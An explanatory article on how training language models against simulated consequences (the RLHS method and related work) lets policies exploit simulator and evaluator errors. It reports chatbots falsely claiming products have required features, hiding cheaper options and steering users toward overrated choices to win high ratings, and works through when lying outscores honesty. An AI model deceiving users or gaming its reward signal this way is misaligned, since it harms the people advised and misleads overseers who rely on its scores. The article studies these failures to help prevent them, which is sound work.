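# How reinforcement learning exploits errors in language-model consequence simulators

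## Training a language model on simulated consequences

Reinforcement learning scores a system's outputs and trains the system to produce high-scoring outputs more often. For a language model that gives advice, the score usually comes from someone who rates the answer right after reading it. A newer approach bases the score on the advice's predicted consequences. A second language model plays the role of the person who asked, chooses what that person would do, and predicts the result.

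Training on simulated consequences is attractive because whether advice is good or bad depends mostly on what people do with it. But the simulator's predictions can be wrong, and training favours any answer that scores well, including answers that score well only because of a wrong prediction.

### Policy, reward and feedback

The language model being trained is called the policy. Given a conversation, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training shifts those probabilities. Each answer receives a number, called the reward. The training procedure has access only to this number, not to the purpose behind it.

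Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to get such a number for open-ended text. People first compare pairs of answers. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate network that scores any answer, so that its scores agree with the comparisons. Finally they train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual assumption about the comparisons is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

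σ(β(R(A) − R(B)))

where R is the value of each answer to the rater, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and β sets how reliably the rater picks the better one.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one method for the last step. The policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO maximizes the reward minus a penalty, λ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the policy's probability of answer y to prompt x and π_ref is a frozen reference copy. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from that copy.

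Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It works straight from the stored pairs and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again measured against the reference copy. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimizes

−log σ(λ log[π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)] − λ log[π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)])

PPO keeps generating new answers and learning from their rewards, while DPO learns only from answers already in the data set. This is the practical difference between them when errors can be exploited.

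### Why a rating given at once can mislead

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for an 8K television, and the shop has none. The chatbot can admit this, or it can falsely claim that one of the shop's televisions is 8K. The customer may well rate the false answer higher if asked right after the conversation, before the television arrives and they are disappointed to find it isn't 8K.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on cases like this one. Immediate feedback is a rating given right after the answer, before anyone knows the outcome. When the value of an answer depends on later events, such a rating contains a forecast by someone who has just read the answer. The policy can therefore raise its reward by writing answers that make the forecast more optimistic. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim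 at it. *RLHS* calls the resulting behaviour positive illusion, in which answers invent or inflate the good points and play down the bad ones.

Liang and colleagues define true utility as how good the real consequences are for the person advised, written as a discounted sum of rewards over the events after the conversation. The rater's foresight value is the expected utility given what the rater believes about the world once the conversation is over, and they locate the problem in that belief. The hindsight value is the same expectation, but with the belief supplied by a model that predicts outcomes. An answer can then still change what the customer buys, but should no longer change what the television turns out to be. They conclude that the policy has no incentive to distort the simulator, provided the predicting model never reads the conversation.

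They also prove a bound on how far ahead the simulation has to look. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max and the discount factor is γ, then stopping after N steps misstates the difference in utility between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is about 2.2 after 20 steps, which is too large to be useful, and about 0.09 after 50. It covers only the late events that the simulation leaves out, not errors in simulating the early ones, so a developer cannot use it to estimate how much harm a bad simulator does.

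### From answer to simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues used this idea to build a method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). They released a first version of their paper in January 2025 and published it in the Findings of ACL in July 2026.

1. The policy answers the customer. It has a table with the specifications of three televisions, all of them 4K. The customer sees only the prices: $1,021, $1,816 and $1,486.
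2. A language model in the role of the customer makes a decision. It reasons in writing and then chooses between buying A, buying B, buying C and buying nothing, according to the probabilities it gives to the four letters.
3. The simulation supplies the outcome. If the customer bought option A, the customer now learns that it has a 4K screen.
4. A language model judges the service with both the conversation and the outcome in view.
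5. A second conversation, set in another store with the same three items, goes through the same steps, and the model states which store's service it found more satisfactory. The preferred and the rejected conversation form one training pair.
6. PPO or DPO trains the policy on the collected pairs.

Immediate feedback skips the third step. In the paper's example, the policy trained on immediate feedback listed options A and C as 8K, and the simulated customer bought A. The policy trained with hindsight said that none of the three options had 8K, and the customer bought nothing.

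Each part of this procedure can introduce errors. The simulated user is the language model that plays the person who reads the answer and decides what to do. The outcome model predicts what happens next. Together they make up the consequence simulator, and one simulated course of events is called a rollout. The evaluator is the person or model that rates the interaction. A rating given after a real or simulated outcome is called hindsight feedback. An answer's simulated reward is the score it receives based on its simulated consequences. In the main RLHS experiments, a single model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the simulated user, outcome model and evaluator.

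PPO trains the policy against a reward model rather than directly against the simulator. The reward model learned to imitate the simulator's judgments from a fixed set of pairs, so a policy that scores too well may be exploiting the simulator's mistakes, the reward model's mistakes in imitating it, or both.

The two main versions of the paper also differ on the third step. In January 2025 Liang and colleagues wrote that the system provides "ground truth information about the outcome". In the June 2025 version, the outcome model simulates this information, yet the main scores are the same. If the outcomes came from the specification table, the outcome model made no errors in those runs. The runs would then show what hindsight does when the outcomes are right, but provide little evidence about what it does when they are wrong. Someone auditing such a system would want to establish where the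 outcomes came from before looking at any score.

### The experiments

The team tested RLHS on three kinds of advice: shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. Each had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. For every conversation, they drew one category and made up three options, each with a price and eight features. A feature could be present, absent or unspecified, which gives 3^8 = 6,561 possible descriptions per category. Only the policy had the full table of prices and features. The user could see prices in some conversations, and some users had instructions to prefer the cheapest suitable option.

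A hidden table makes it possible to score real results exactly. True utility is 0 if the user chooses nothing and −1 if the chosen option lacks the feature the user requires. If the option does have it, the utility is the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 gets about 0.77. (In the January version the score is simply 1 when the customer does not care about price.)

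The policies were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each task, the team collected 10,000 training pairs, 1,000 validation pairs and 1,200 test cases. Generating the full set of pairs took more than two days, and fine-tuning took one to two days on L40 graphics processors.

The researchers tested two amounts of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the evaluator gets limited information about the outcome, such as whether the item the customer bought has the required feature. With oracle hindsight, it gets full information. A third variation replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own, much smaller model. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B with PPO on the shopping task. The researchers rescaled the ratings from a five-point scale to a range of −1 to 1.

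| Training signal | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Partial hindsight, Llama-3.1-70B as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.31 | 0.24 |

In the first row, the rating of 0.97 is equivalent to about 4.9 out of 5, so the simulated customers were very happy with the service. But their outcomes averaged −0.71. Since no outcome scores below −1, at least 71 percent of them bought something without the one feature they had insisted on.

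Hindsight raised true utility from clearly negative to slightly positive, but it did not produce a good adviser. The best policy in the table reaches 0.24. If the three feature descriptions come up equally often, about 30 percent of conversations contain no option with the required feature confirmed, and a perfect adviser would average around 0.70.

DPO showed the same pattern in a milder form. Immediate feedback led to a rating of 0.95 and a true utility of −0.51, while partial hindsight led to a rating of 0.35 and a true utility of 0.18. The gap in utility between PPO and DPO under immediate feedback was statistically significant, as one would expect if a policy that keeps writing new answers finds more ways to get high ratings from the evaluator. In the restaurant and course advice tasks, with Llama-3-8B, ratings also rose under immediate feedback while true utility fell. Some of the effect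 of training on shopping carried over to other tasks. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common falsehoods, the shopping-trained models did worse than before training if they had received immediate feedback and better if they had received hindsight feedback.

Liang and colleagues warn that partial hindsight may still reward a policy for concealing prices, and they give an example. A simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770 respectively. The policy, which had been trained on partial hindsight, said that only option A qualified, and the customer bought it. The outcome looked fine because the dishwasher had adjustable racks, and nothing in it showed that a cheaper machine would have done as well. They attribute this to the missing information about the other items. This single example does not show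 whether training made such answers more common.

### The human study

The results would matter much less if they held only for simulated customers, so the team recruited 200 people through Prolific, an online panel, and split them across ten shopping scenarios from the test set. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and ten used one trained with DPO on partial hindsight.

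Participants got a requirement, asked about features or prices, received pre-generated replies, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

The first ratings were nearly equal, 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 3.69 for the hindsight one. After the outcome, the immediate-feedback chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight chatbot's was almost unchanged at 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for immediate feedback and 0.43 for hindsight, and the regret rate, the share of people who regretted their decision, was 0.64 for immediate feedback and 0.23 for hindsight. First ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight chatbot, but there was no significant correlation for the immediate-feedback one.

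This is the best available evidence that training on simulated hindsight can help real people, since the participants were human and the utilities came from the table. However, the online task took only five minutes, and its ten scenarios were all about shopping, with assigned wishes and prewritten replies. It is unclear whether the training would also help when consequences are harder to simulate than the result of a purchase.

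A separate check compared Llama-3.1-70B directly with people in ten scenarios from the training set, with 30 participants each. The model's preference between two stores matched the human majority every time, and its purchases matched people's in 95 percent of cases. With only ten scenarios, however, the true rate of agreement on preferences could be as low as about 74 percent at the usual confidence level. A more important limitation is that the check used conversations from the data that training started with. A policy trained for a long time on simulated reward produces different conversations, and the model is most likely to disagree with people on those.

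### Simulator exploitation

Simulator exploitation is a policy's gain in simulated reward that comes from the simulator's errors and not from better real results. A little notation makes this precise. Put simulated reward and true utility on the same scale. Let S(π) be the average simulated reward of a policy π, U(π) its average true utility, and E(π) = S(π) − U(π) the amount by which the simulator overrates it. When training turns policy π0 into policy π1,

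S(π1) − S(π0) = [U(π1) − U(π0)] + [E(π1) − E(π0)]

The first bracket is real improvement. The second, when it is positive, is exploitation.

Training can exploit a simulator's errors only if they favour some answers over others. If the simulator overrates every answer by 0.2, the error does no harm because it cancels when training compares answers. Exploitation can happen even while advice improves. If simulated reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and true utility rises from 0.2 to 0.5, customers are better off, but only half of the simulated gain is real. The same arithmetic applies to overoptimization of an ordinary reward model, which has been studied for much longer.

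Immediate feedback fits the definition loosely too. The evaluator's private forecast does the job of a consequence simulator, and a very exploitable one.

In the results table, the policy trained with the smaller, weaker simulator received a higher rating but had a lower true utility. It ended at a rating of 0.49 and a true utility of 0.12 when the assistant's own model was the simulator, compared with 0.41 and 0.18 when Llama-3.1-70B was. We would expect this pattern if the policy were exploiting the simulator's errors.

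Several more ordinary explanations predict the same result. A small model probably makes more random mistakes about what customers do and what they receive. These mistakes add noise to the training pairs, so a policy trained on them improves less even if it exploits no errors. The evaluator may also matter. In all four rows of the table, a higher rating goes with lower true utility, perhaps partly because evaluators become stricter as they see more of the outcome. Ratings and utility also measure slightly different things, even on a common scale. An honest "none of these will suit you" earns a utility of 0 but may deserve four stars, so the gap between the two columns does not measure E(π) alone.

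Separating these explanations would require scoring the same policy with the small simulator, the large simulator and the table at several points in training, not just at two end points. In any case, using the weaker simulator lowered true utility by only 0.06, compared with the 0.89 gap between partial hindsight and immediate feedback. In this setting, even simulating the consequences with a 7-billion-parameter model was far better than no simulation. However, the setting is an easy one, with four possible decisions and an outcome that depends on whether a television has a feature.

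### Simulation in current training research

RLHS is unusual in running the simulation through to an outcome. More of the recent work simulates the user or a computer environment and takes the reward from that simulation.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys text world models, its term for models that predict in words what follows an action, such as a web page, a program's output or a user's reply. It describes rapid growth in the field from 2025 onward. In Simia, one of the systems it covers, a language model simulates the user, the assistant and the environment at once. From a handful of real examples, Simia produced more than 90,000 artificial transitions without access to the real environment. Such data contains no outside check on whether the simulated environment behaves like the real one.

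A user simulator needs its own training to resemble people. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train one by reinforcement learning, using a language model to judge how hard its replies are to tell from the real user's. One intended use is to improve the training of AI assistants. However, rewarding a simulator for sounding like the user is still quite different from rewarding it for predicting what the user does next, which is what RLHS depends on.

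*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also describes training an assistant, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in multi-turn conversations with simulated users. The training used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward came either from an external judge model or from the simulated user's own assessment of each reply. Assistants trained on the simulated user's assessments did better on WildBenchV2, a benchmark that checks answers against a list of criteria, and their training needed much less computation. This gives developers a good reason to take the reward from the simulator. But an assessment after every turn is still immediate feedback, even though it comes from a simulated person, and the benchmark does not measure whether anyone was better off for following the advice.

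## Finding where an answer can influence its own predicted outcome

A policy can affect a simulation only by writing an answer, so a search for exploitable errors can start with that text and follow it from one model to the next. For a single piece of advice, the simulated reward of an answer y is

S(y) = Σ_a p(a|y) Σ_o P(o|a, y) g(o, y)

Here p(a|y) is the probability that the simulated user takes action a after reading the answer y, P(o|a, y) is the probability that the outcome model then predicts outcome o, and g(o, y) is the evaluator's rating. The answer appears in all three factors. A developer can remove it from the last two, but has to check that no part of it remains in them.

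### Which models read the answer

The simulated user has to read the answer for the advice to have any effect. In Liang and colleagues' formal model of advice, the AI's goal is to influence the person's internal state towards choices that earn more reward. That state includes beliefs and can also include things like mood or focus of attention. Influence over the user is therefore not an error in itself. An auditor mainly needs to know what else the simulated user receives. In the television task, the simulated user never sees the features, so it cannot check a claim about resolution.

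The outcome model needs the action and the facts that determine its outcome. If a shopper buys option A, whether they now own an 8K television depends on what option A is, not on what the chatbot said about it. But a developer might pass the whole transcript to the outcome model, since that is the easiest way to describe what has happened so far. The outcome model's prompt then includes any false claims in the chatbot's answer.

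The evaluator needs the outcome, and also the conversation if the rating is meant to cover the quality of the service.

| Component | What it needs | What the answer's wording can change |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | The answer, the person's wishes, the facts a real person would see | Which action follows |
| Outcome model | The action and the relevant facts | The predicted result of the same action, if the wording reaches its prompt |
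| Evaluator | The outcome, and perhaps the conversation | The rating of the same result |

Direct influence occurs in the lower two rows, where the answer's wording changes the outcome model's prediction or the evaluator's judgment even though the facts and the action are the same. Steering occurs through the top row, where the answer leads the simulated user to an action whose outcome the simulator overrates. The outcome model can make this error even if its input doesn't include the answer.

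The chatbot's claims can also reach the outcome model indirectly. In the transcripts that Liang and colleagues publish, the simulated customer gives a reason along with the choice. One customer, misled by the chatbot, buys a television because "it meets my absolute requirement of 8K resolution". If a developer removes the conversation from the outcome model's prompt but passes on this sentence as the description of the action, the outcome model still receives the false claim, which may be more convincing in the customer's words. Passing on only the letter of the chosen option would avoid this. Summaries of the conversation and notes written about the customer afterwards can leak the claim in the same way. An auditor should therefore read the complete prompts that the outcome model received in actual runs, not only the template.

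### The case for keeping the outcome model apart

The argument behind RLHS rests on two definitions that differ in one place. Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, for example which televisions have 8K. Let z_H be the person's internal state at that moment. EU(s, z_H) is the expected utility if the world is in state s and the person acts on z_H. The foresight value is

V_foresight(z_H) = E[EU(s, z_H)], where s comes from b(s | z_H)

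and b is the person's belief about the world. The hindsight value is

V_hindsight(z_H) = E[EU(s, z_H)], where s comes from P_W(s | z_W)

and P_W is the belief of the predicting model, given that model's own internal state z_W.

An answer can raise its foresight value in two ways. It can lead the person to act better, which raises EU for the world as it is. Or it can change b so that the average covers a more favorable set of worlds, without changing what the person will actually get. An evaluator who rates the answer right away cannot tell these two effects apart.

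The hindsight value takes s from a different source. If z_W does not depend on the answer, changing the answer's wording cannot make the imagined world more favorable. The answer still affects z_H, which remains inside EU because the person uses z_H to choose an action. The formal model then computes the next state from the current state and the action alone, without using z_H.

Liang and colleagues base their claim that the policy has no incentive to distort the simulator on this reasoning. They apply it even to an inaccurate predicting model, since its inaccuracies do not depend on the AI's output. In their July 2026 abstract, they also say that the result holds when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model.

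The argument depends on the text the outcome model receives, and two copies of the same network can receive different text. However, the copy used for prediction must stay frozen. If training updated the policy and the outcome model together, the policy could receive higher rewards because the predictions had become more favorable, even with no false claim in any prompt. In the main RLHS experiments, the preference pairs were complete before fine-tuning began, so this could not happen while the policy was learning.

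The argument holds only if the outcome model's prompt leaves out the conversation. Calling a component a world model does not guarantee that its prompt does so.

### A false claim about option A

For example, suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and only the expensive option B has 8K. If the chatbot says so, the shopper buys B half the time and otherwise leaves. Buying B is worth 1 because it is the cheapest suitable option, and leaving is worth 0, so the average utility is 0.5.

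The chatbot could instead claim that the much cheaper option A has 8K. The shopper then buys A 90 percent of the time. Each purchase is worth −1 because A lacks 8K, so the true average is −0.9.

Let q be the probability that the outcome model treats the false claim as true. If it does, it predicts a satisfied customer with a cheap 8K television, an outcome worth 1; otherwise it predicts an outcome worth −1. The average value of a purchase is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and since 90 percent of shoppers buy, the simulated utility is 0.9(2q − 1).

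| Answer | True utility | Simulated, outcome model reads only the attribute table | Simulated, outcome model also reads the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only B has 8K" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "A has 8K" | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9(2q − 1) |

The lie scores higher than the honest answer when 0.9(2q − 1) > 0.5, or when q is above about 0.78. An outcome model that reads only the attribute table predicts −0.9, however well the chatbot words the claim.

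The threshold depends on what honesty has to offer. If the false claim leads to a purchase with probability p and the honest answer earns h, the lie wins once

q > (1 + h/p) / 2

When none of the televisions has 8K, an honest answer can't offer the user one, so h is 0 and lying scores higher once q exceeds one half. This is the case in which the RLHS policy trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed 8K screens.

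Training on comparisons also changes the value of q above which the lie is rewarded. An RLHS training pair records which of two conversations, each with one simulated outcome, was better, but not by how much. A disastrous purchase therefore counts as the same loss against a good purchase as buying nothing does. If the evaluator always picks the better outcome and splits ties evenly, the lie in this example wins more than half the comparisons once q exceeds about 0.70. If the outcome model treats the claim as true three times in four, training would therefore penalize the lie when using average scores but reward it when using comparisons.

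The same arithmetic applies to immediate feedback, with q as the shopper's belief. If the claim leaves the shopper 95 percent sure that A has 8K, the foresight value of the lie is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.5 for honesty. An outcome model that takes the conversation as input and also assigns 95 percent probability to A having 8K gives the lie the same value, so even with the extra simulation step, the incentive to lie is the same as under immediate feedback.

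Training can also raise q, because the policy controls the wording. Adding a made-up model number or a plausible reason for the low price might lead an outcome model to accept a claim it would otherwise have rejected. So a q of 0.6 measured at the start of training would give little reassurance that q won't be higher by the end.

### Whether the RLHS experiments met the condition

Liang and colleagues do not provide enough information to tell whether the conversation was left out of the outcome model's prompt. The appendix of their June 2025 version includes the prompts for rating satisfaction, choosing a purchase and comparing two stores, but not the one for the outcome model.

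The pseudocode for the feedback loop does not settle the question either. In it, a function f computes the next state from the current state, the current action and the person's current observation, and the person's first observation is the AI's answer. Taken literally, the pseudocode passes the answer to the function that produces outcomes. This may be loose notation, because the line above also draws the person's actions from the AI's policy, presumably by mistake.

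If the outcomes came straight from the specification table, as the January 2025 version suggests, the condition held automatically, because persuasive wording in an answer cannot change the result of a table lookup. The experiments would then not have tested whether a policy exploits errors in a separated outcome model.

If a language model wrote the outcomes with the conversation in its prompt, the condition failed, and the good results would have another explanation. For example, that model might also have had the table and relied on it over the chatbot's claims. In this case, the results give some evidence about q. True utility ended far higher with hindsight than with immediate feedback, and in the ten scenarios of the human study, the hallucination rate was 80 percent for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 0 for the hindsight chatbot. These differences would be unlikely if the outcome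 model had usually accepted false claims. However, ten scenarios are few, and the human study used a DPO policy, which has less chance to find wording that influences the simulator.

Including the history in the prompt makes sense when a model's predictions are used for planning, since what the agent has already done determines what it will find. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) prints the prompt of a world model for ALFWorld, a text environment in which an agent does household tasks. The model receives the history of actions and observations and predicts the next few steps, including likely observations and key objects. The agent uses the forecast to choose its next action. But if someone adapted such a prompt to score advice, and the chatbot's messages counted as actions, the outcome model would receive every claim the chatbot made.

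### The evaluator still reads the conversation

Even if the outcome model is perfectly separated from the answer's wording, the evaluator still sees that wording. The people who compared two stores were told to consider "both your shopping experience and the item you ultimately purchased".

This is reasonable because customers care whether a chatbot was rude or left out half the answer, and the outcome of a purchase won't show that. But it also means a pleasant falsehood can still be rewarded. Suppose the evaluator's rating is a weighted average of the outcome and the impression left by the conversation, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The false claim about option A leaves an impression of 1, and the honest answer leaves an impression of 0. Their outcomes average −0.9 and 0.5, as before. Because the false claim's outcome is so bad, it gets the higher rating only if the outcome counts for less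 than about 42 percent of the rating.

The wording matters more when outcomes are similar or when the evaluator learns little about them. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information before rating the service a second time. If the training simulation works the same way, the evaluator can judge these cases only by the conversation. If a chatbot says none of the televisions has 8K when B does, the shopper leaves with a utility of 0 instead of 0.5, and nothing afterwards contradicts the chatbot's claim.

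One conversation from the study that compared human and model preferences comes close to this. A customer wanted a cordless vacuum cleaner, and the chatbot replied that options A and B were "not cordless, as their power type is not specified". The chatbot treated the missing information as a definite no, and the customer bought nothing. If A or B was cordless, neither the customer nor an evaluator in the same position would have found out.

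Partial hindsight, where the outcome shows only whether the purchase has the required feature, also leaves other claims unchecked. A policy trained on immediate feedback told one shopper that a $1,438 television had 8K resolution and HDR (a wider range of brightness and colour). It did have 8K but, according to the table, not HDR. An evaluator who learned only about the resolution would have no evidence that the HDR claim was false. Each product has eight features, so an evaluator who learns about one of them may have to rely on the chatbot's claims for up to seven others.

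Liang and colleagues do prove a theorem about how an evaluator with hindsight will choose, but it rules out this kind of influence by assumption. Suppose the evaluator sees N steps of events after the conversation, and let ΔR be the difference in total reward between two courses of events. By the theorem, the evaluator prefers the first with a probability in the range

σ(β(ΔR ± γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)))

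With γ = 0.9, β = 1, rewards between −1 and 1 and 50 steps, an evaluator comparing two equally good courses of events would choose each one 48 to 52 percent of the time. But the theorem assumes that the evaluator responds only to the rewards in the events, whereas a real person or a language model may also be swayed by a charming conversation. The theorem also takes the events as given, so it doesn't account for outcomes that the simulation got wrong.

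PPO adds a reward model, r(x, y), which also reads the answer. It receives the prompt x and the answer y but not the outcome, so it has to estimate how an evaluator with hindsight would have judged the answer. Its errors can therefore depend on the answer's wording even if the outcome model never received any of it, and an audit of only the outcome model would miss them. If the prompt includes the specification table, the reward model has the facts it needs to catch a false claim about a feature, but it may not have learned to check the claim against the table.

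### Steering towards an unknown

In the next example, the outcome model never receives the answer, and the evaluator scores only the outcome. A shopper again needs an 8K television. Options A and B lack 8K, and option C's resolution is not specified. In reality, 30 percent of televisions described like C have 8K, but the outcome model assumes that 70 percent do.

If the chatbot says that no option has confirmed 8K, the shopper buys nothing, so the simulated and true utilities are both 0. If it recommends C, the shopper buys it 90 percent of the time. The simulated utility is then 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.3) = +0.36, but the true utility is 0.9 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.36. Training therefore favours the recommendation, even though it leaves the average customer worse off.

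In this example, the outcome model predicts 70 percent whatever the chatbot says. The simulated user may also behave exactly as a real customer would. The chatbot does not have to lie, since "The resolution isn't listed, but C is the one I'd go for" contains no false statement and may produce the same purchases as a lie would.

This is where the independence argument falls short. Liang and colleagues are right that the inaccuracies of a separated outcome model do not depend on the answer, as long as the action stays the same. But the answer helps decide the action, and so it decides which inaccuracies count. Let E(a, y) be the amount by which the simulator overrates action a after answer y. If the simulated user acts as a real person would, replacing answer y0 with answer y changes the average error by

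Σ_a [p(a|y) − p(a|y0)] E(a, y0) + Σ_a p(a|y) [E(a, y) − E(a, y0)]

The first sum is steering and the second is direct influence. If the outcome model doesn't see the answer and the evaluator judges only the outcome, the second sum is zero, but the first is unchanged. In the example, the error is 0 for buying nothing and 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8 for buying C. The recommendation moves 90 percent of shoppers from buying nothing to buying C, so the steering term is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is the whole gap between +0.36 and −0.36.

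Separation therefore blocks direct influence on the outcome model, but the policy can still steer toward options that the simulator already overrates. This gives it fewer options to exploit than it has without separation, when it can make any option look good by describing it well enough to an outcome model that accepts its descriptions. A choice among three televisions may include no overrated option, but at least one is likely when advice can lead to thousands of different actions.

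Whether an overrated option does harm also depends on the alternatives. If option B had confirmed 8K and an honest recommendation of it earned 0.5, steering the shopper to C would earn less, a simulated 0.36. It would earn more only if the outcome model assumed 8K in more than about 78 percent of cases, the same threshold as for the lie about option A. If televisions like C really had 8K in 60 percent of cases, a simulator that assumed 90 percent would overrate C, but recommending C over buying nothing would still be good advice.

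### Unspecified features in the RLHS tasks

The RLHS tasks contain many situations like the one with option C. If a feature is equally likely to be present, absent or unspecified, about 26 percent of conversations have no option confirmed to have the required feature and at least one option where that feature is unspecified. The outcome model cannot determine from a table what happens when the customer buys such an item, and the utility formula has no separate value for an unknown, so someone has to choose a rule.

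Policies trained on immediate feedback exploited such gaps. In three of the published transcripts, it was unspecified whether the cheapest option (televisions at $1,010 and $953, and a dishwasher at $584) had the feature the customer wanted. Each time, the chatbot claimed that it did, and the customer bought it. In the two television conversations, the policies trained with partial hindsight offered only the televisions confirmed to have the feature and recommended the cheaper one. One of these policies also told the customer that the cheapest television's 3D capability was not specified.

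These are a few examples the researchers picked, but they fit a simulation that counts unspecified features as missing. Under that rule, recommending a product with an unspecified feature earns −1 for each purchase, and the policy learns to avoid it. The incentive could return if the outcome model instead guessed the feature from what such products usually have, as language models readily do. The risk may be greater when one model both plays the simulated user and predicts the outcome, as Llama-3.1-70B did in the main experiments. A model that tends to assume new televisions have 8K will be more likely both to buy one without confirmation and to predict that the purchase worked out.

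A different gap appears in the conversation where the policy trained with hindsight hid the cheaper of two suitable dishwashers. Under the utility formula, the customer's purchase is worth 770/950, or about 0.81. An outcome that shows only that the racks are adjustable makes the purchase look as good as the cheaper machine, so the simulator overrates it by about 0.19. But an honest recommendation would have earned the same simulated reward. Training therefore doesn't correct the bad advice, but a policy would need some further reason to learn it, such as an evaluator who likes short, confident answers.

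### When the action contains the answer

All of this assumes that a developer can describe the action without repeating the answer. This is easy for a purchase, because a one-letter label can identify the option the person chose. It is harder when people use the text itself. Someone who asks for help with a letter to their landlord may send the draft word for word, and the outcome model then needs the draft as input to predict the landlord's reply.

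In some of the uses that Liang and colleagues propose, an answer could influence its own predicted outcome. They suggest hindsight simulation for code, with tests on new data, and for mathematical proofs, where the model would have to validate its proof in varied simulated scenarios, including edge cases. Running the code gives a result that comments in the file cannot change. If a language model only predicts what the code would do, a comment claiming that the function handles empty input becomes part of the evidence for that prediction. Leaving the conversation out of the prompt does not help, because the claim is part of the action itself. The same problem arises with a letter that misstates a tenant's rights. A real landlord might check them, but the outcome model may predict what happens as if the letter were correct.

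## Predicting when more optimization will make real results worse

An error in a simulator does harm only if training exploits it. To predict what training will do, a developer needs to know how often the policy writes answers that the simulator overrates, by how much the simulator overrates them, and how strongly the training method favors high scores.

Any method that favours high simulated reward also favours overestimates. A high score can come from good consequences or from a simulator error, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The top-scoring answers are therefore, on average, both better and more overrated than usual. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

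### Picking the best of n answers

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to optimize against a simulator. The policy writes n answers to the same prompt, the simulator scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change, so the amount of optimization depends only on n.

Suppose that 99% of answers are ordinary. Their true utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the simulator adds an independent error with the same distribution. The other 1% have a true utility of −1 but a simulated reward of 8, perhaps because they contain a false claim that the outcome model always treats as true.

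Among ordinary answers, utility and error vary equally, so on average half of any high score comes from utility. The best of ten ordinary answers has an average score of 2.18 and an average utility of 1.09. But ten answers include at least one of the rare ones with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent. A rare answer then almost certainly has the highest score, because an ordinary answer scores above 8 only about once in 130 million. The expected true utility is therefore 0.904 × 1.09 − 0.096 × 1 = 0.89.

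| n | Chance that a rare answer is present | Simulated reward of the winner | True utility of the winner | True utility without rare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.73 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| 15 | 14% | 3.23 | 0.92 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 63% | 6.37 | 0.02 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 8.00 | −1.00 | 2.29 |

True utility peaks at about n = 15, and almost all of the benefit is gone by n = 100. Simulated reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that column would see steady progress.

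The last column shows that selecting for errors does not always make real results worse. Without the rare answers, error still makes up half of the winner's score at every n, but the real half keeps growing as n increases.

The average size of the errors barely distinguishes the two cases. Adding the rare answers raises the average absolute error from 0.80 to 0.88. The mean squared error rises more, from 1 to 1.8, but if the errors on every answer were normally distributed with the same mean squared error, the true utility would still be 1.50 at n = 100 and 1.94 at n = 1,000. The rare answers ruin the result because the largest overestimates belong to bad answers.

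### Which errors cause a decline

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general rule for best-of-n. Rank a prompt's answers by score, and let Q(u) be the average true utility of answers at quantile u, so that Q(0.99) describes answers that outscore 99 percent of the others. The expected true utility of the winner is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du

The factor n u^(n−1) concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. At n = 64, nearly half its weight lies above the 99th percentile. V(n) can fall only if Q decreases somewhere. In the example, Q rises with the score until the top 1 percent, where it drops to −1.

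They also show that if such a defect affects only the top share δ of scores, it can change the expected utility by at most (r_max − r_min)(1 − (1 − δ)^n), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible utilities. The effect is small until n approaches 1/δ, so the defect can stay hidden until then. For example, if a simulator is tested with 16 answers per prompt, a defect in the top 1 in 10,000 scores could change the result by at most 0.16 percent of the utility range, so the test would reveal almost nothing about it.

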